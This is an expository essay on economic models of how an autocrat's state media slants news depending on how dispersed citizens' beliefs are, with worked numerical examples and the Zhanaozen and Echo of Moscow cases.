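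Two common families of curves fit the definition. Any two single-peaked Beta distributions with the same peak can be ranked, and so can any two normal distributions with the same mean that have been cut off at 0 and 1. In both families, α raises the density to some power greater than one and rescales it. For the normal distributions, the power is the ratio of the two variances, so the one with the larger variance is more dispersed.

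In 2006, Justin Johnson and David Myatt introduced a way to rank distributions by their spread, which they used to study advertising and product design. It rotates the cumulative curve, here v, around a given point. Rotating around an arbitrary point could move the ruler's target either up or down, so Molavi and Gitmez needed the point to depend on the distribution itself.

### Why wider disagreement means less lying

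The main theorem in *Informational Autocrats, Diverse Societies* compares two monolithic societies whose rulers have the same prior. If h₁ is more dispersed than h₂, the ruler's best σ0 is no higher with h₁ than with h₂. The proof relies on the fact that the marginal citizen is exactly as common as the average.

Start in the more dispersed society, with its target μ̂₁, and suppose that this is below 1. (If it is 1, the other society's target can't be higher.) At μ̂₁, the height of h₁ equals its average height between 0 and μ̂₁:

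h₁(μ̂₁) = v₁(μ̂₁)/μ̂₁.

Applying α to both sides gives h₂(μ̂₁), the height of the less dispersed curve at the same threshold, on the left and α of the average of h₁ on the right.

Jensen's inequality says that if a function is convex, the average of its values is at least as large as its value at the average. Squaring is convex, for instance. The average of 1 and 3 is 2, whose square is 4, but the average of their squares, 1 and 9, is 5. Applied to α, the inequality says that the average of α(h₁) between 0 and μ̂₁ is at least as large as α of the average of h₁. But α(h₁) is just h₂, so its average is v₂(μ̂₁)/μ̂₁. Putting these together,

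v₂(μ̂₁)/μ̂₁ ≥ h₂(μ̂₁).

In the less dispersed society, people with the threshold μ̂₁ are no more common than people with lower thresholds are on average. A ruler there who aimed at μ̂₁ would be at or past his stopping point. The inequality means that G₂(μ̂₁) is zero or negative, and G₂ is positive only below μ̂₂. Hence μ̂₂ ≤ μ̂₁.

If p is below both targets, the formula for σ0 applies in both societies. Since σ0 falls as μ̂ rises, the ruler lies less in the more dispersed society, where the target is higher. If p is at or above both targets, he gives no news in either society. If p is between them, he gives no news in the less dispersed society but still has to inform people in the more dispersed one. With p = 0.74, for example, a ruler facing Beta(3,3) gives no news, while a ruler facing Beta(2,2) has to let his station admit incompetence about one time in twenty.

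At a threshold of 0.75, the density of Beta(2,2) is 1.125, equal to its average from 0 to 0.75. The density of Beta(3,3) at 0.75 is 1.05, below its average of 1.20 up to that point. To persuade people who need a posterior of 0.75, the ruler would have to send good news less often, and too few of them exist under Beta(3,3) to make that worthwhile. His best target for Beta(3,3) solves 24μ² − 45μ + 20 = 0, which gives μ̂ ≈ 0.724.

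| Thresholds | Target μ̂ | σ0 | Chance of good news | Share persuaded | Expected support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2,2) | 0.750 | 0.222 | 53.3% | 84.4% | 45.0% |
| Beta(3,3) | 0.724 | 0.254 | 55.2% | 86.7% | 47.9% |
| Beta(5,5) | 0.693 | 0.295 | 57.7% | 89.3% | 51.5% |
| All at 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 80.0% | 100% | 80.0% |

The prior is 0.4 throughout, and the societies are listed from most to least dispersed. Honest news would get the ruler 40 percent support in every row, so the last column also shows how much he gains from controlling the media. Control doubles his support when all citizens are identical but adds only five percentage points in the Beta(2,2) society.

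Most of the drop comes from the first small differences among citizens. Suppose thresholds follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05. Two thirds of citizens then have thresholds between 0.45 and 0.55, so by most standards they still agree. The ruler's best target is 0.589, which persuades 96 percent of citizens. To reach it he has to cut σ0 to 0.47, and his expected support is 65 percent. If the standard deviation doubles to 0.1, σ0 falls to 0.37 and his expected support to 57 percent.

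### Who gains from the disagreement

Since σ1 = 1 in all monolithic societies, a lower σ0 always means more informative news in Blackwell's sense. Changing about 4 percent of the Beta(2,2) ruler's bad reports into good ones would reproduce the Beta(3,3) ruler's station. So no citizen, whatever her prior and cost, would do worse on average with the station from the Beta(2,2) society, which is the more dispersed of the two.

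The typical citizen may gain the most from having sceptical neighbours. If good news persuades a citizen who shares the ruler's prior, her expected gain is p − c × (chance of good news). With a cost of 0.5, she gains 0.124 in the Beta(3,3) society and 0.133 in the Beta(2,2) society, but nothing when everyone is like her. The ruler has to make good news believable enough to persuade someone whose threshold is well above 0.7. Because all citizens see the same news, she gets a more reliable report than he would have needed to persuade her alone.

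In these examples, the ruler's expected support falls from 47.9 percent under Beta(3,3) to 45 percent under the more diverse Beta(2,2), because good news comes less often and persuades fewer people when it does. Gitmez, Molavi and Sonin (2025) also conclude, in *Propaganda and Repression in Diverse Societies*, that propaganda is less effective where opinions are more diverse. The theorem gives only the direction of the effect, and its size depends on the case. Between these two societies, σ0 changes by only three percentage points, which would be hard to detect in the output of a real television station.

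### Competence as a matter of degree

So far the ruler has been either competent or not. Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, extend the result to a ruler whose competence θ can be anywhere between 0 and 1, as long as citizens share his prior. A citizen's payoff from supporting him is still θ − c, so her decision depends only on her average estimate of θ. They prove that the ruler still chooses more informative news when thresholds are more dispersed in Molavi and Gitmez's sense, whatever the prior distribution of θ. More informative news makes citizens' estimates vary more.

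The best rule also has a familiar form, which Curello and Sinander credit to the economist Anton Kolotilin. The station reveals exactly how bad the ruler is if his quality falls below some cutoff, and otherwise says only that he is above it. It therefore manipulates citizens only by lumping mediocre rulers together with excellent ones.

If the ruler's competence θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and thresholds follow Beta(2,2), the cutoff is exactly 0.25. Citizens who hear that the ruler is above the cutoff estimate his competence at 0.625.

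At that estimate, 72 percent of citizens in a Beta(3,3) society would support the ruler, compared with 68 percent in this one. His best cutoff is slightly lower with Beta(3,3) thresholds, at about 0.247, so he hides slightly more.

The extension requires citizens to share a prior. When competence is a matter of degree, one citizen's average estimate no longer determines the estimate of a neighbour who started from a different prior. Curello and Sinander prove that when the ruler's support depends on more than one average, their general conclusion about more informative news holds only in trivial cases, where he would always reveal everything or nothing.

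## What does the ruler do when society is divided?

In a divided society, many citizens will support the ruler if they see even a slight chance that he is competent, many others need to be nearly certain, and few are in between. The value function v is therefore concave at first and then convex. Molavi and Gitmez prove that the ruler's best reporting rule still needs only two messages, but now the good news is always true and he slants the bad news.

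Suppose the ruler and all citizens share a prior of 0.4, so that each citizen's threshold is again her cost, and let the density of thresholds be h(μ) = 12(μ − 1/2)². The density is zero at a threshold of 0.5 and rises to 3 at thresholds of 0 and 1. Only 12.5 percent of citizens have thresholds between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with 69 percent in the Beta(2,2) society. The area under h from 0 to μ is v(μ) = 4(μ − 1/2)³ + 1/2.

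### Why the good news is always true

With a value function of this shape, the concave closure follows v from the bottom left corner up to a posterior μ̂, then runs in a straight line to the top right corner. In this society, μ̂ is 0.25.

Between 0.25 and 1 the string is above the curve, so the ruler should never leave the representative citizen with a posterior in that range. Suppose his station sometimes gives a mildly favourable report that leaves her at 0.6, where 50.4 percent of the population supports him. He could replace it with two reports, one that takes her to 1 with probability 7/15 and one that takes her to 0.25 with probability 8/15. Everybody supports him at 1 and 43.75 percent do at 0.25, so his average support rises to 70 percent. Mild praise gains him little because raising her posterior from 0.25 to 0.6 wins over less than 7 percent of the population.

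Below 0.25 the curve is concave, so the ruler gains by merging reports. If his station sends two equally frequent bad reports, one that moves the representative citizen's belief to 0 and one that moves it to 0.25, his support after bad news averages 21.9 percent. If he merges them into one report that moves her belief to 0.125, his support is 28.9 percent.

So good news has to raise her posterior to 1, which requires that an incompetent ruler's station never report it (σ0 = 0). Bad news has to leave her posterior above 0, which requires that a competent ruler's station sometimes report it too. Manipulation in a divided society therefore consists of reporting bad news when the ruler is competent, and Molavi and Gitmez measure it by how far σ1 falls short of 1.

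A ruler lets his own station criticise him even when he is competent, because this keeps his firm supporters. If the station criticised only incompetent rulers, a single critical report would prove that he was one, and in this model even his most loyal citizens would then leave him. If it also criticises competent rulers, his supporters can hear the criticism and still hope that he is competent. The table shows the results with σ0 fixed at 0. In every row where good news occurs, all citizens support him after hearing it.

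| σ1 | Chance of good news | Posterior after bad news | Share who support him after bad news | Expected support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 40% | 0 | 0% | 40.0% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 0.14 | 31.8% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.25 | 43.8% | 55.0% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 0.33 | 48.1% | 53.3% |
| 0 | 0% | 0.40 | 49.6% | 49.6% |

At the best σ1, the station criticises the ruler 80 percent of the time. These reports lose him very little support, because 49.6 percent of citizens would support him with no news and 43.75 percent still do after bad news. The other 20 percent of the time, the station reports good news, which persuades the half of the population that would otherwise refuse him.

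The 43.75 percent who are firm supporters back the ruler after either report, so, as Molavi and Gitmez note, they have no reason to follow the news. They would have a reason to follow an honest station, because they would learn from it when to stop supporting him. A firm supporter with a cost of 0.2 has an expected gain of 0.2 from supporting the ruler, whether or not she watches his station, and honest news would raise it to 0.32. A firm sceptic with a cost of 0.9 gets 0.02 from the ruler's news and would get 0.04 from honest news. The supporter therefore loses six times as much from the manipulation as the sceptic does.

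The ruler can't use the strategy that works in a monolithic society. His best station in the Beta(2,2) society always praised a competent ruler and praised an incompetent one two times in nine. In a divided society, good news from that station would raise the representative citizen's belief that he is competent only to 0.75, which would persuade 56 percent of the population, and bad news would persuade nobody. His expected support would be 30 percent, less than he gets from honest news or no news.

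### How far bad news should lower belief

To find the best σ1 exactly, it is easier to count the citizens who refuse to support the ruler. After good news, nobody does. Bad news leaves the representative citizen at some posterior μ, and so with a doubt of 1 − μ. Her doubt must average 1 − p, and good news leaves her with none, so bad news must come with probability (1 − p)/(1 − μ). The expected share of citizens who refuse is therefore

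(1 − p)/(1 − μ) × (1 − v(μ)).

The ruler wants this to be as small as possible. If he lets bad news lower belief a little further, he can send it less often, but when it comes he loses the citizens whose thresholds are just below μ. The gain and the loss balance when

h(μ̂)(1 − μ̂) = 1 − v(μ̂).

In the example, both sides equal 0.5625 at μ̂ = 0.25. Dividing by 1 − μ̂ shows that the density at μ̂ must equal the average density between μ̂ and 1, which is 0.75 here. In a monolithic society, the marginal citizen was a sceptic whom good news only just won over. Now the marginal citizen is a supporter whom bad news only just fails to drive away. Bayes' rule then gives

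σ1 = (p − μ̂) / (p(1 − μ̂)),

which is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5 when p is 0.4.

If few citizens are firm supporters, the ruler has little support to protect. When h(0) is 1 or less, the density at every threshold up to the dip is below the average density at higher thresholds. The ruler then does best to report honestly, letting bad news lower belief to zero.

### Why an unpopular ruler stays silent

When the prior is below μ̂, the ruler reveals nothing. Suppose that everyone in the example puts the probability that he is competent at 0.2. With no news, 39.2 percent support him. Now suppose a station reports good news in half of the good states and none of the bad ones. Good news then comes 10 percent of the time, and bad news lowers the representative citizen's posterior to 0.11. The ruler's expected support falls to 33.8 percent, and honest news would cut it to 20 percent.

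If he adds a very small chance ε of good news, it wins over the 60.8 percent of citizens who now refuse, so he gains 0.608ε. But the rest of the time, the absence of good news lowers belief by about 0.8ε. The density of thresholds at 0.2 is 1.08, so he loses about 0.86ε in support. With a prior of 0.4, the same change gains him 0.504ε and loses him only 0.072ε, because few citizens have thresholds near 0.4.

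When society is divided, an unpopular ruler should say nothing. He still has many supporters, and many of them would leave if their opinion of him fell even a little. This differs from a monolithic society, where the popular ruler is the one who says nothing.

Molavi and Gitmez treat silence here as σ1 = 0, a station that never praises the ruler, so citizens learn nothing from it. Above μ̂, σ1 rises with the prior. In the example, σ1 is 0.22 at a prior of 0.3, 0.5 at 0.4, 0.78 at 0.6 and 0.92 at 0.8. A better reputation therefore makes the ruler more honest in a divided society, whereas it made him lie more in a monolithic one. He has to keep the same marginal supporter after bad news whatever the prior, and a better reputation lets him do that with fewer false criticisms.

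### Wider disagreement and a stronger ruler

Molavi and Gitmez reverse their dispersion ordering for divided societies, so that applying a convex, increasing function α to a density now makes it more dispersed. The function still magnifies the tall parts of the curve, which are now at the ends. For example, α(x) = 5x²/9 turns 12(μ − 1/2)² into 80(μ − 1/2)⁴. The height at the ends rises from 3 to 5, and the share of citizens with thresholds between 0.25 and 0.75 falls from 12.5 percent to 3.1 percent.

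The paper's second theorem is that if two divided societies have rulers with the same prior, the ruler of the more dispersed society manipulates no more than the other, so his σ1 is at least as high. The proof follows the one for monolithic societies, with averages taken above the marginal citizen instead of below her.

In the less dispersed society, the density at the ruler's best μ̂ is no higher than the average density between μ̂ and 1. (The two are equal, except that the density at μ̂ may be lower when μ̂ is 0.) Applying α to both sides of this inequality turns the left-hand side into the more dispersed society's density at the same threshold. By Jensen's inequality, α of the average is no larger than the average of α, which is the more dispersed society's average density between μ̂ and 1. So in that society, too, citizens with this threshold are no more common, on average, than citizens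 with higher ones. Its ruler can let bad news lower belief at least as far, which means that his best μ̂ is no higher and his σ1 is no lower.

In the quadratic society, the density at 0.25 and the average density above it are both 0.75. In the quartic society, the density at 0.25 is 0.31 and the average above it is 0.69. Few supporters in the quartic society are close to leaving, so the ruler can make bad news franker without losing many of them, which lets him send good news more often. The results for p = 0.4 are as follows.

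| Density of thresholds | μ̂ | σ1 | Chance of good news | Share who support him after bad news | Expected support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(μ − 1/2)² | 0.250 | 0.50 | 20.0% | 43.8% | 55.0% |
| 80(μ − 1/2)⁴ | 0.197 | 0.63 | 25.3% | 45.9% | 59.6% |

The news in the second society is more informative in Blackwell's sense, since changing about a fifth of its good reports into bad ones would reproduce the news in the first. The ruler's support is also 4.6 percentage points higher there, and he gains more from controlling the media. With no news he would have about 50 percent support in either society, and his station adds 5.4 points to that in the first and 9.6 in the second.

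In the extreme case, half the citizens support the ruler if there is almost any chance he is competent, and the other half support him only if they are nearly certain of it. He can then report almost honestly, keeping the first half whatever happens and winning the second half whenever he is competent. His support averages close to 70 percent. This case is an exception to Gitmez and colleagues' conclusion, from their model with repression, that propaganda is less effective in diverse societies.

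The ruler gains in these examples because the valley is symmetric, so spreading citizens out gives him as many firm supporters as firm sceptics. If the lowest point is at a threshold of 0.4 instead, sceptics outnumber supporters from the start. Going from a squared curve to a fourth-power one then cuts the share of citizens with thresholds below 0.4 from 23 percent to 12 percent. The ruler again becomes more honest, as the theorem implies, with σ1 rising from 0.83 to 0.94, but his expected support falls from 42.1 to 40.5 percent. The theorem covers how much he manipulates, but whether he benefits depends on which extreme the population moves towards.

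### The bloggers of Zhanaozen

Molavi and Gitmez interpret the strategy as tolerating a few independent outlets that are usually hostile, since few rulers would tell a state broadcaster to criticise them four times out of five. The outlets' hostility makes them credible, which helps the ruler when they report something in his favour during a crisis. Molavi and Gitmez cite research finding that messages are more persuasive when they come from the people least expected to send them, and they give two examples from autocracies.

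In December 2011, police in Zhanaozen, an oil town in western Kazakhstan, opened fire on crowds after months of strikes. Officials counted 14 dead in the town, according to *Kazak Spin Doctors Explain Police Shootings*, a report from IWPR, a group that trains local journalists and publishes their work. President Nursultan Nazarbayev's government declared a state of emergency and cut the town's phone and internet connections. Officials expected this to restore calm, but the lack of information made things worse, according to *Social media, online activism and government control in Kazakhstan* (Beisembayeva, Papoutsaki and colleagues, 2013). In the following weeks, the prime minister's office invited some of the country's most popular bloggers to see the town for themselves.

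Molavi and Gitmez take their account from *Blogging Zhanaozen* (Lewis 2016), a study of bloggers' posts written afterwards. Six bloggers, most of whom called themselves independent, spent two days in the town. Lewis judged them "quite effective at reassuring readers that the city was outwardly calm" and that rumours of morgues full of corpses were unfounded. He also found that even independent bloggers repeated central parts of the state's version of events.

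Beisembayeva and colleagues give a less flattering account. Other Kazakh bloggers nicknamed the visitors the "bloody bloggers", and an opposition group organised its own trip to offer a different perspective. So the visit may have reassured people who were merely worried, but it apparently did not win over the firm sceptics, for whom the ruler in the model reserves his good news.

The order of events also fits poorly with a policy fixed in advance. The government tried silence first and turned to the bloggers when silence failed. It already knew what had happened in the town when it chose whom to invite, so it is unclear whether it would have invited anyone if the morgues had been full. The government also did not usually leave critics alone. Beisembayeva and colleagues report that it blocked LiveJournal, then the country's most popular blogging platform, in 2008, and closed around 40 opposition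 outlets in 2012. Its own policy had done nothing to build the reputation for independence that it relied on when it invited the bloggers.

### Echo of Moscow

The other example is the liberal Russian radio station Echo of Moscow, which openly criticised the Kremlin although the state gas company Gazprom owned most of it. On 4 February 2012, during protests over a fraudulent parliamentary election, the authorities staged a huge rally for Vladimir Putin in Moscow on the same day as opposition demonstrations. The station reported the size of both in every news bulletin from six to ten that evening. Its figures, from the organisers, the police, its own journalists and independent experts, all suggested that Putin's side had turned out more people.

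Molavi and Gitmez write that Putin used the station to give a credible account of the rally and so discouraged protests elsewhere. They cite Anton Sobolev's dissertation, *Dictators in the Spotlight* (2019), which covers the same episode. Sobolev reasons that people who hear about such a rally know the regime may have bribed or coerced some of the crowd. But filling a square this way is expensive for a ruler whom almost nobody likes, so a large crowd is still some evidence of support.

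In his numerical example, a dissident thinks there is a one in three chance that moderates support the ruler, and a one in five chance that a moderate who doesn't would accept a bribe to attend a rally. If he hears about a rally from a station he believes is right 80 percent of the time, he raises the chance that moderates support the ruler to five in nine. If he hears about it from state television, which would report a rally whether or not one took place, he leaves that chance at one in three.

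Sobolev compared protests in 33 regional capitals where people could hear the station with protests in 43 where they could not, in the forty days before and after the rally. After the rally, the average number of protests fell from 3.9 to 1.6 in the cities with the station and from 2.9 to 1.7 in the others. The station had chosen its cities mainly by size and location, and Sobolev found no sign that local politics influenced the choice. When he adjusted for the chance that a city would have the station, the estimated fall was about 3 protests in the cities that had it and 1.5 elsewhere. Turnout fell by 0.57 people per thousand residents in the cities with the station and by 0.21 in the others.

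The difference in turnout is not statistically significant without the adjustment. Cities with the station also already had more protests, so the number could fall further there, although Sobolev found that protests in cities with and without the station had followed similar trends before the rally.

This is decent evidence that good news from a hostile source can help a ruler, but weaker support for the strategy in the model. Sobolev writes that he is not arguing that the government used the station strategically. He suggests the Kremlin may have tolerated it for other reasons: it answered Western criticism, gave discontented people an outlet, informed officials, and had a small audience that already disliked the government. His reasoning about rallies also assumes that most people are neither committed dissidents nor loyalists, which is closer to a monolithic society than to a divided one.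 And he measured protests, which Molavi and Gitmez's model does not cover.

The rallies raise a doubt about whether the base is captive. *A Well-Organized Play* (Smyth, Sobolev and Soboleva, 2013) describes them as campaign events at which the Kremlin used nationalist and traditional symbols to define and activate its core voters. In the model, firm supporters need no attention because supporting the ruler only requires a high enough opinion of him. But a ruler who needs them to vote or attend rallies has to spend some effort on people who already agree with him.

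Still, Echo of Moscow comes closer than the bloggers to a policy fixed in advance. Gazprom had controlled the station since 2001 without replacing its journalists or changing its editorial line. So although the rally was improvised, by 2012 listeners already had more than a decade of evidence that the station's journalists would criticise the government when they saw reason to.

The Kremlin then damaged that credibility. Putin accused the station of indecent attacks on him, and within two weeks of the rally a reshuffle removed the editor-in-chief, his deputy and two independent directors from its board. Putin's spokesman called it a routine rotation. Malashenko (2012), in *For Whom The Bell Tolls*, thought that nobody believed the spokesman, and that listeners would now wonder whether someone had ordered the station's earlier criticism of the Kremlin.

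A suspicion like this hurts the ruler especially in a divided society, because good news persuades firm sceptics only if it is close to proof. In the quadratic example, everyone supports the ruler after good news as long as citizens are sure that σ0 is 0. If they believe instead that the station would praise an incompetent ruler one time in ten, the same news raises the representative citizen's posterior only to 0.77, and 58 percent of citizens support him.

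## Does more diversity always mean less manipulation?

More diversity in a society's preferences and beliefs does not always lead an autocrat to manipulate information less. Molavi and Gitmez summarise their two theorems by writing that it does, but each theorem covers only some pairs of societies, and it is easy to find other pairs for which the summary is false.

### Which societies the theorems compare

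The ordering behind the theorems is stricter than the everyday idea of spread. Because α turns one density into the other, thresholds that are equally common in one society must be equally common in the other. The Beta(2,2) society is symmetric around 0.5, so a threshold of 0.3 is as common as one of 0.7, and the ordering can rank this society only against others with the same symmetry. If sceptics slightly outnumber supporters in a second society, the theorems do not apply to the pair, even if citizens of the second society disagree much more.

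Both theorems also assume that the two rulers have the same prior. This matters because a better reputation makes a ruler lie more in a monolithic society and less in a divided one. Curello and Sinander looked for changes in the prior that would always make a sender more informative, whatever he stands to gain from each belief. They proved that no such change exists when the state can take any value in a range, as when competence is a matter of degree.

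Neither theorem compares a monolithic society with a divided one. Molavi and Gitmez note that the ruler's strategy changes between the two, which makes the amount of manipulation hard to compare. They plot his best reporting rule, at a prior of 0.4, for a family of symmetric Beta densities that runs from a single peak through a uniform density to two spikes at 0 and 1. As the peak flattens, σ0 falls. Beyond the uniform density, σ0 is zero and σ1, which measures a different kind of lie, rises towards 1.

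A report is misleading if it gives good news about an incompetent ruler or bad news about a competent one. In the Beta(2,2) society, 13.3 percent of reports are misleading. The share falls to 10.2 percent as the peak flattens towards an even spread. It jumps to 15.3 percent once the curve has even a slight dip, then falls to zero as citizens move to the extremes.

The jump can happen because, at the even spread, v(μ) = μ and the ruler expects 40 percent support whatever he reports, so a tiny bump or dip in the curve can decide his strategy. Just before the jump he lies by praising incompetent rulers, and the misleading share is about 0.255p. Just after it he lies by criticising competent ones, and the share is about 0.255(1 − p). So for priors between roughly 0.2 and 0.8, the ruler misleads citizens more often once society becomes divided if his prior is below a half, and less often if it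 is above a half.

### Two camps

Many people would call a country polarized if it had two camps that agree internally but not with each other. Molavi and Gitmez therefore avoid the word for their divided societies, where the extremes shade gradually into a thin middle. *On Monotone Persuasion* (2024), which identifies the outlets a government would ban, uses "polarized" for a society whose distribution of citizens' types has two peaks. Such a society is neither monolithic nor divided in the sense of the theorems.

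Suppose the ruler and all citizens have a prior of 0.4, and half the citizens have one threshold and half have another. In the table, the two thresholds move further apart while their average stays at 0.5.

| Thresholds | Posterior after bad news | Posterior after good news | Misleading reports | Expected support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.35 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 21.5% | 61.5% |
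| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 30% | 62.5% |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 68.75% |

Between the second and third rows the camps move further apart and the news becomes more misleading. The ruler has changed his strategy.

The ruler has two main options. He can report bad news only when it is true, as in a monolithic society. Good news then persuades both camps if it raises belief to the higher threshold, b, and he gets everyone's support with probability p/b. Or he can keep belief from ever falling below the lower threshold, a. The friendlier camp then supports him after every report, and good news also wins over the other camp.

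With thresholds of 0.35 and 0.65, the ruler gets 61.5 percent support if he makes bad news always true and 58.3 percent if he holds on to the friendlier camp. The prior of 0.4 is barely above 0.35, so he can send good news only one time in six without bad news driving that camp away. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, he can send it one time in four. Holding on to the friendlier camp then gets him 62.5 percent, while making bad news always true gets him only 57.1 percent because good news has to be more convincing.

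The two strategies are equally good for the ruler when the thresholds are 1/3 and 2/3. At that point the share of misleading reports jumps from 20 percent to 33 percent. It then falls steadily as the camps move further apart, because under the new strategy it equals the lower threshold, a. After bad news the ruler is competent with probability a, and after good news he is incompetent with probability 1 − b, which is also a. The share returns to 20 percent only when the thresholds reach 0.2 and 0.8.

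The jump remains when thresholds vary smoothly within each camp. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, the share of misleading reports rises from 18 percent to 33 percent as the camps' average thresholds move from 0.35 and 0.65 to 0.3 and 0.7.

Misleading reports are only one measure of manipulation. Blackwell's ordering does not rank the stations in the second and third rows, because one station's bad news proves the ruler incompetent while the other's good news is stronger. A sceptic with a cost of 0.66 would prefer the station in the third row, since the other station's good news never persuades her. But with a prior of 0.3 the comparison is clear. In the society with thresholds of 0.35 and 0.65, the ruler's station always sends good news about a competent ruler and lies about an incompetent one 23 percent of the time. In the society with thresholds of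 0.3 and 0.7, the friendlier camp already supports him and he does best to tell citizens nothing, so wider disagreement leaves them with no information.

### Spread and average

A society can also change because its citizens become more sceptical or more sympathetic on average. The Beta(2,3) and Beta(3,2) densities are mirror images with the same spread, but the average threshold is 0.4 in the first and 0.6 in the second. With a prior of 0.4, the ruler of the more sympathetic society aims at a posterior of 0.54 and lies 57 percent of the time in the bad state. The ruler of the more sceptical one aims at 0.89 and lies 8 percent of the time. By comparison, moving from Beta(3,3) to the wider Beta(2,2) cut the ruler's lying only from 25 to 22 percent.

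Molavi and Gitmez separate their question from an earlier one, studied by Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, about how inclined citizens are to be persuaded. The earlier work compares value functions when one is a convex, increasing function of the other. For thresholds, this means that higher thresholds are increasingly common in one society relative to the other. Beta(3,2) and Beta(2,3) meet this condition because the ratio of their densities, μ/(1 − μ), rises with μ. The ruler is more honest in the society with relatively more people at the sceptical end. Removing the sceptics would make the average citizen less sceptical, and Gitmez and Sonin find that the ruler can then influence the remaining citizens more heavily.

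Anyone comparing real countries could easily confuse the effect of diversity with the effect of average scepticism. Citizens disagree more in the Beta(2,2) society, where the standard deviation of thresholds is 0.22, than in the Beta(3,2) society, where it is 0.20. Yet the ruler of the Beta(2,2) society lies 22 percent of the time in the bad state, compared with 8 percent in the Beta(3,2) society, because his citizens are less sceptical on average.

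The ordering also lets the average change, because it fixes only the peak. For example, squaring the Beta(2,3) density and rescaling it gives Beta(3,5), which is less dispersed and has the same peak at 1/3, but the average threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.375. When the distribution of thresholds is lopsided, part of the theorem's dispersion effect therefore comes from a shift in the average threshold, the usual measure of average opinion.

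### Wider disagreement about the ruler

Some increases in diversity can lead the ruler to lie more, even in a society that starts out monolithic. Suppose all citizens have a cost of 0.5 and the ruler's prior is 0.4, but citizens' priors vary symmetrically around 0.5. Half of them then support him without any news. The table starts with the society whose citizens agree most about his competence.

| Citizens' priors | Target μ̂ | σ0 | Expected support |
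|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(3,3) | 0.563 | 0.52 | 55.3% |
| Beta(2,2) | 0.536 | 0.58 | 52.0% |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | none | 1 (no news) | 50.0% |

The ruler lies more as opinions about him spread out, until his news is uninformative. In the top two rows, bad news is always true, so a higher σ0 also makes the news less informative in Blackwell's sense.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns thresholds. The Beta(3,3) priors are less dispersed than the Beta(2,2) priors in Molavi and Gitmez's sense, but converting them into thresholds stretches the scale unevenly. The resulting virtual densities peak at different places, about 0.35 and 0.31, so the ordering cannot rank them. A ranking of priors carries over to thresholds if the ruler's prior and the common cost add up to 1, because each citizen's threshold is then one minus her prior. Here they add up to 0.9, and the ranking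 does not carry over.

The ruler stops sooner when opinions are more spread out because some of the people he would otherwise persuade next are too far away to be worth reaching. Suppose he aims at 0.536. With Beta(2,2) priors, the density of just-undecided citizens at that point is 1.30, the same as the average density below it, so he has no reason to aim higher. With the narrower Beta(3,3) priors, the density there is 1.51 and the average below it is 1.38, so it is worth lying a little less to reach the next few people.

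The same example shows why Molavi and Gitmez could not use the rotation order of Johnson and Myatt. That order ranks one distribution as more dispersed than another if their cumulative curves cross once and the first curve is higher to the left of the crossing and lower to the right, like the second curve turned clockwise. In these two societies the cumulative curve is v, the share of citizens who support the ruler at each belief. The curves for Beta(2,2) and Beta(3,3) priors cross once, at 0.4, and the Beta(2,2) curve is higher on the left and lower on the right. By the rotation order, citizens with Beta(2,2) priors disagree more, yet their ruler lies more.

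A rotation determines only which side of the crossing point gains support. The ruler's target depends on the slope of v as well as its height, and a rotation can make the curve steeper or flatter at that target. Molavi and Gitmez's ordering excludes the rotations that would lower the target, but it also can't rank many pairs that the rotation order can.

### When does a sender reveal more?

Curello and Sinander address the question without assuming anything about diversity. They compare two versions of the curve (here v) that links belief to the sender's payoff, and look for the condition under which one always leads him to reveal more than the other.

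Their condition compares v with the straight line joining its points at any two beliefs. If the line lies on or above the curve everywhere between them, the ruler does at least as well by splitting citizens' belief into those two as by leaving it at any value in between. One curve is coarsely more convex than a second if every pair of beliefs that passes this test on the second curve also passes it on the first. Wherever the line is strictly above the second curve, the corresponding line must also be strictly above the first. So a ruler with the first curve would like to split beliefs wherever a ruler with the second would.

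Curello and Sinander prove that a sender whose curve becomes coarsely more convex never switches to strictly less informative news, whatever the prior. They also prove that if the curve does not become coarsely more convex, he switches to strictly less informative news at some prior.

The two camps fail the test. When the thresholds are 0.35 and 0.65, a line from belief 0 to belief 0.65 lies above the curve between those beliefs. At 0.35 its height is 0.54, while only half the citizens support the ruler. When the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.7, only half the citizens support him at 0.65, so the line from belief 0 to belief 0.65 has a height of 0.23 at 0.3, where half already support him. The ruler therefore says nothing when the prior is 0.3, because he would rather leave belief there than split it.

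Molavi and Gitmez's ordering always passes the test. Curello and Sinander show this by extending an argument from an early version of the paper: greater dispersion makes v coarsely more convex in both monolithic and divided societies, so both theorems follow as special cases. They also note that a 2025 paper by Gitmez and colleagues has replaced the earlier one and keeps a version of its main result. But the general condition does not involve dispersion. A sender's curve can become coarsely more convex for other reasons, such as the addition of any convex function. The result therefore depends on how strongly the ruler wants to split beliefs, and greater diversity is only one thing that can strengthen that desire.

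A ruler who never switches to less informative news doesn't necessarily switch to more informative news, because some pairs of reporting rules can't be ranked by how informative they are. If the ruler is either competent or not, this problem doesn't arise, and a coarsely more convex curve always gives citizens at least as much information. If competence is a matter of degree, the shape of the curve also matters.

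Curello and Sinander explain this with a sender whose best station tells citizens only whether the state is above or below some level X. For a ruler, the state is his competence. Now suppose the ruler's payoff changes only for beliefs below X, in a way that makes it worth revealing everything there. His best station then reveals his exact competence up to some level lower than X and groups all higher levels together. Citizens learn more about terrible rulers but can no longer tell a ruler just below X from an excellent one, so neither station is more informative than the other.

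Curello and Sinander call the condition that rules this out the crater property. It concerns any stretch where the curve flattens, then steepens, then flattens again. The dip between the two flattening parts has to be "steep-walled, wide, and shallow", like a crater. More exactly, tangents drawn to the curve on each side of the dip must not cross above the curve. Neither the S-shaped curve of a monolithic society nor the curve of a divided society has such a dip, so both satisfy the property automatically.

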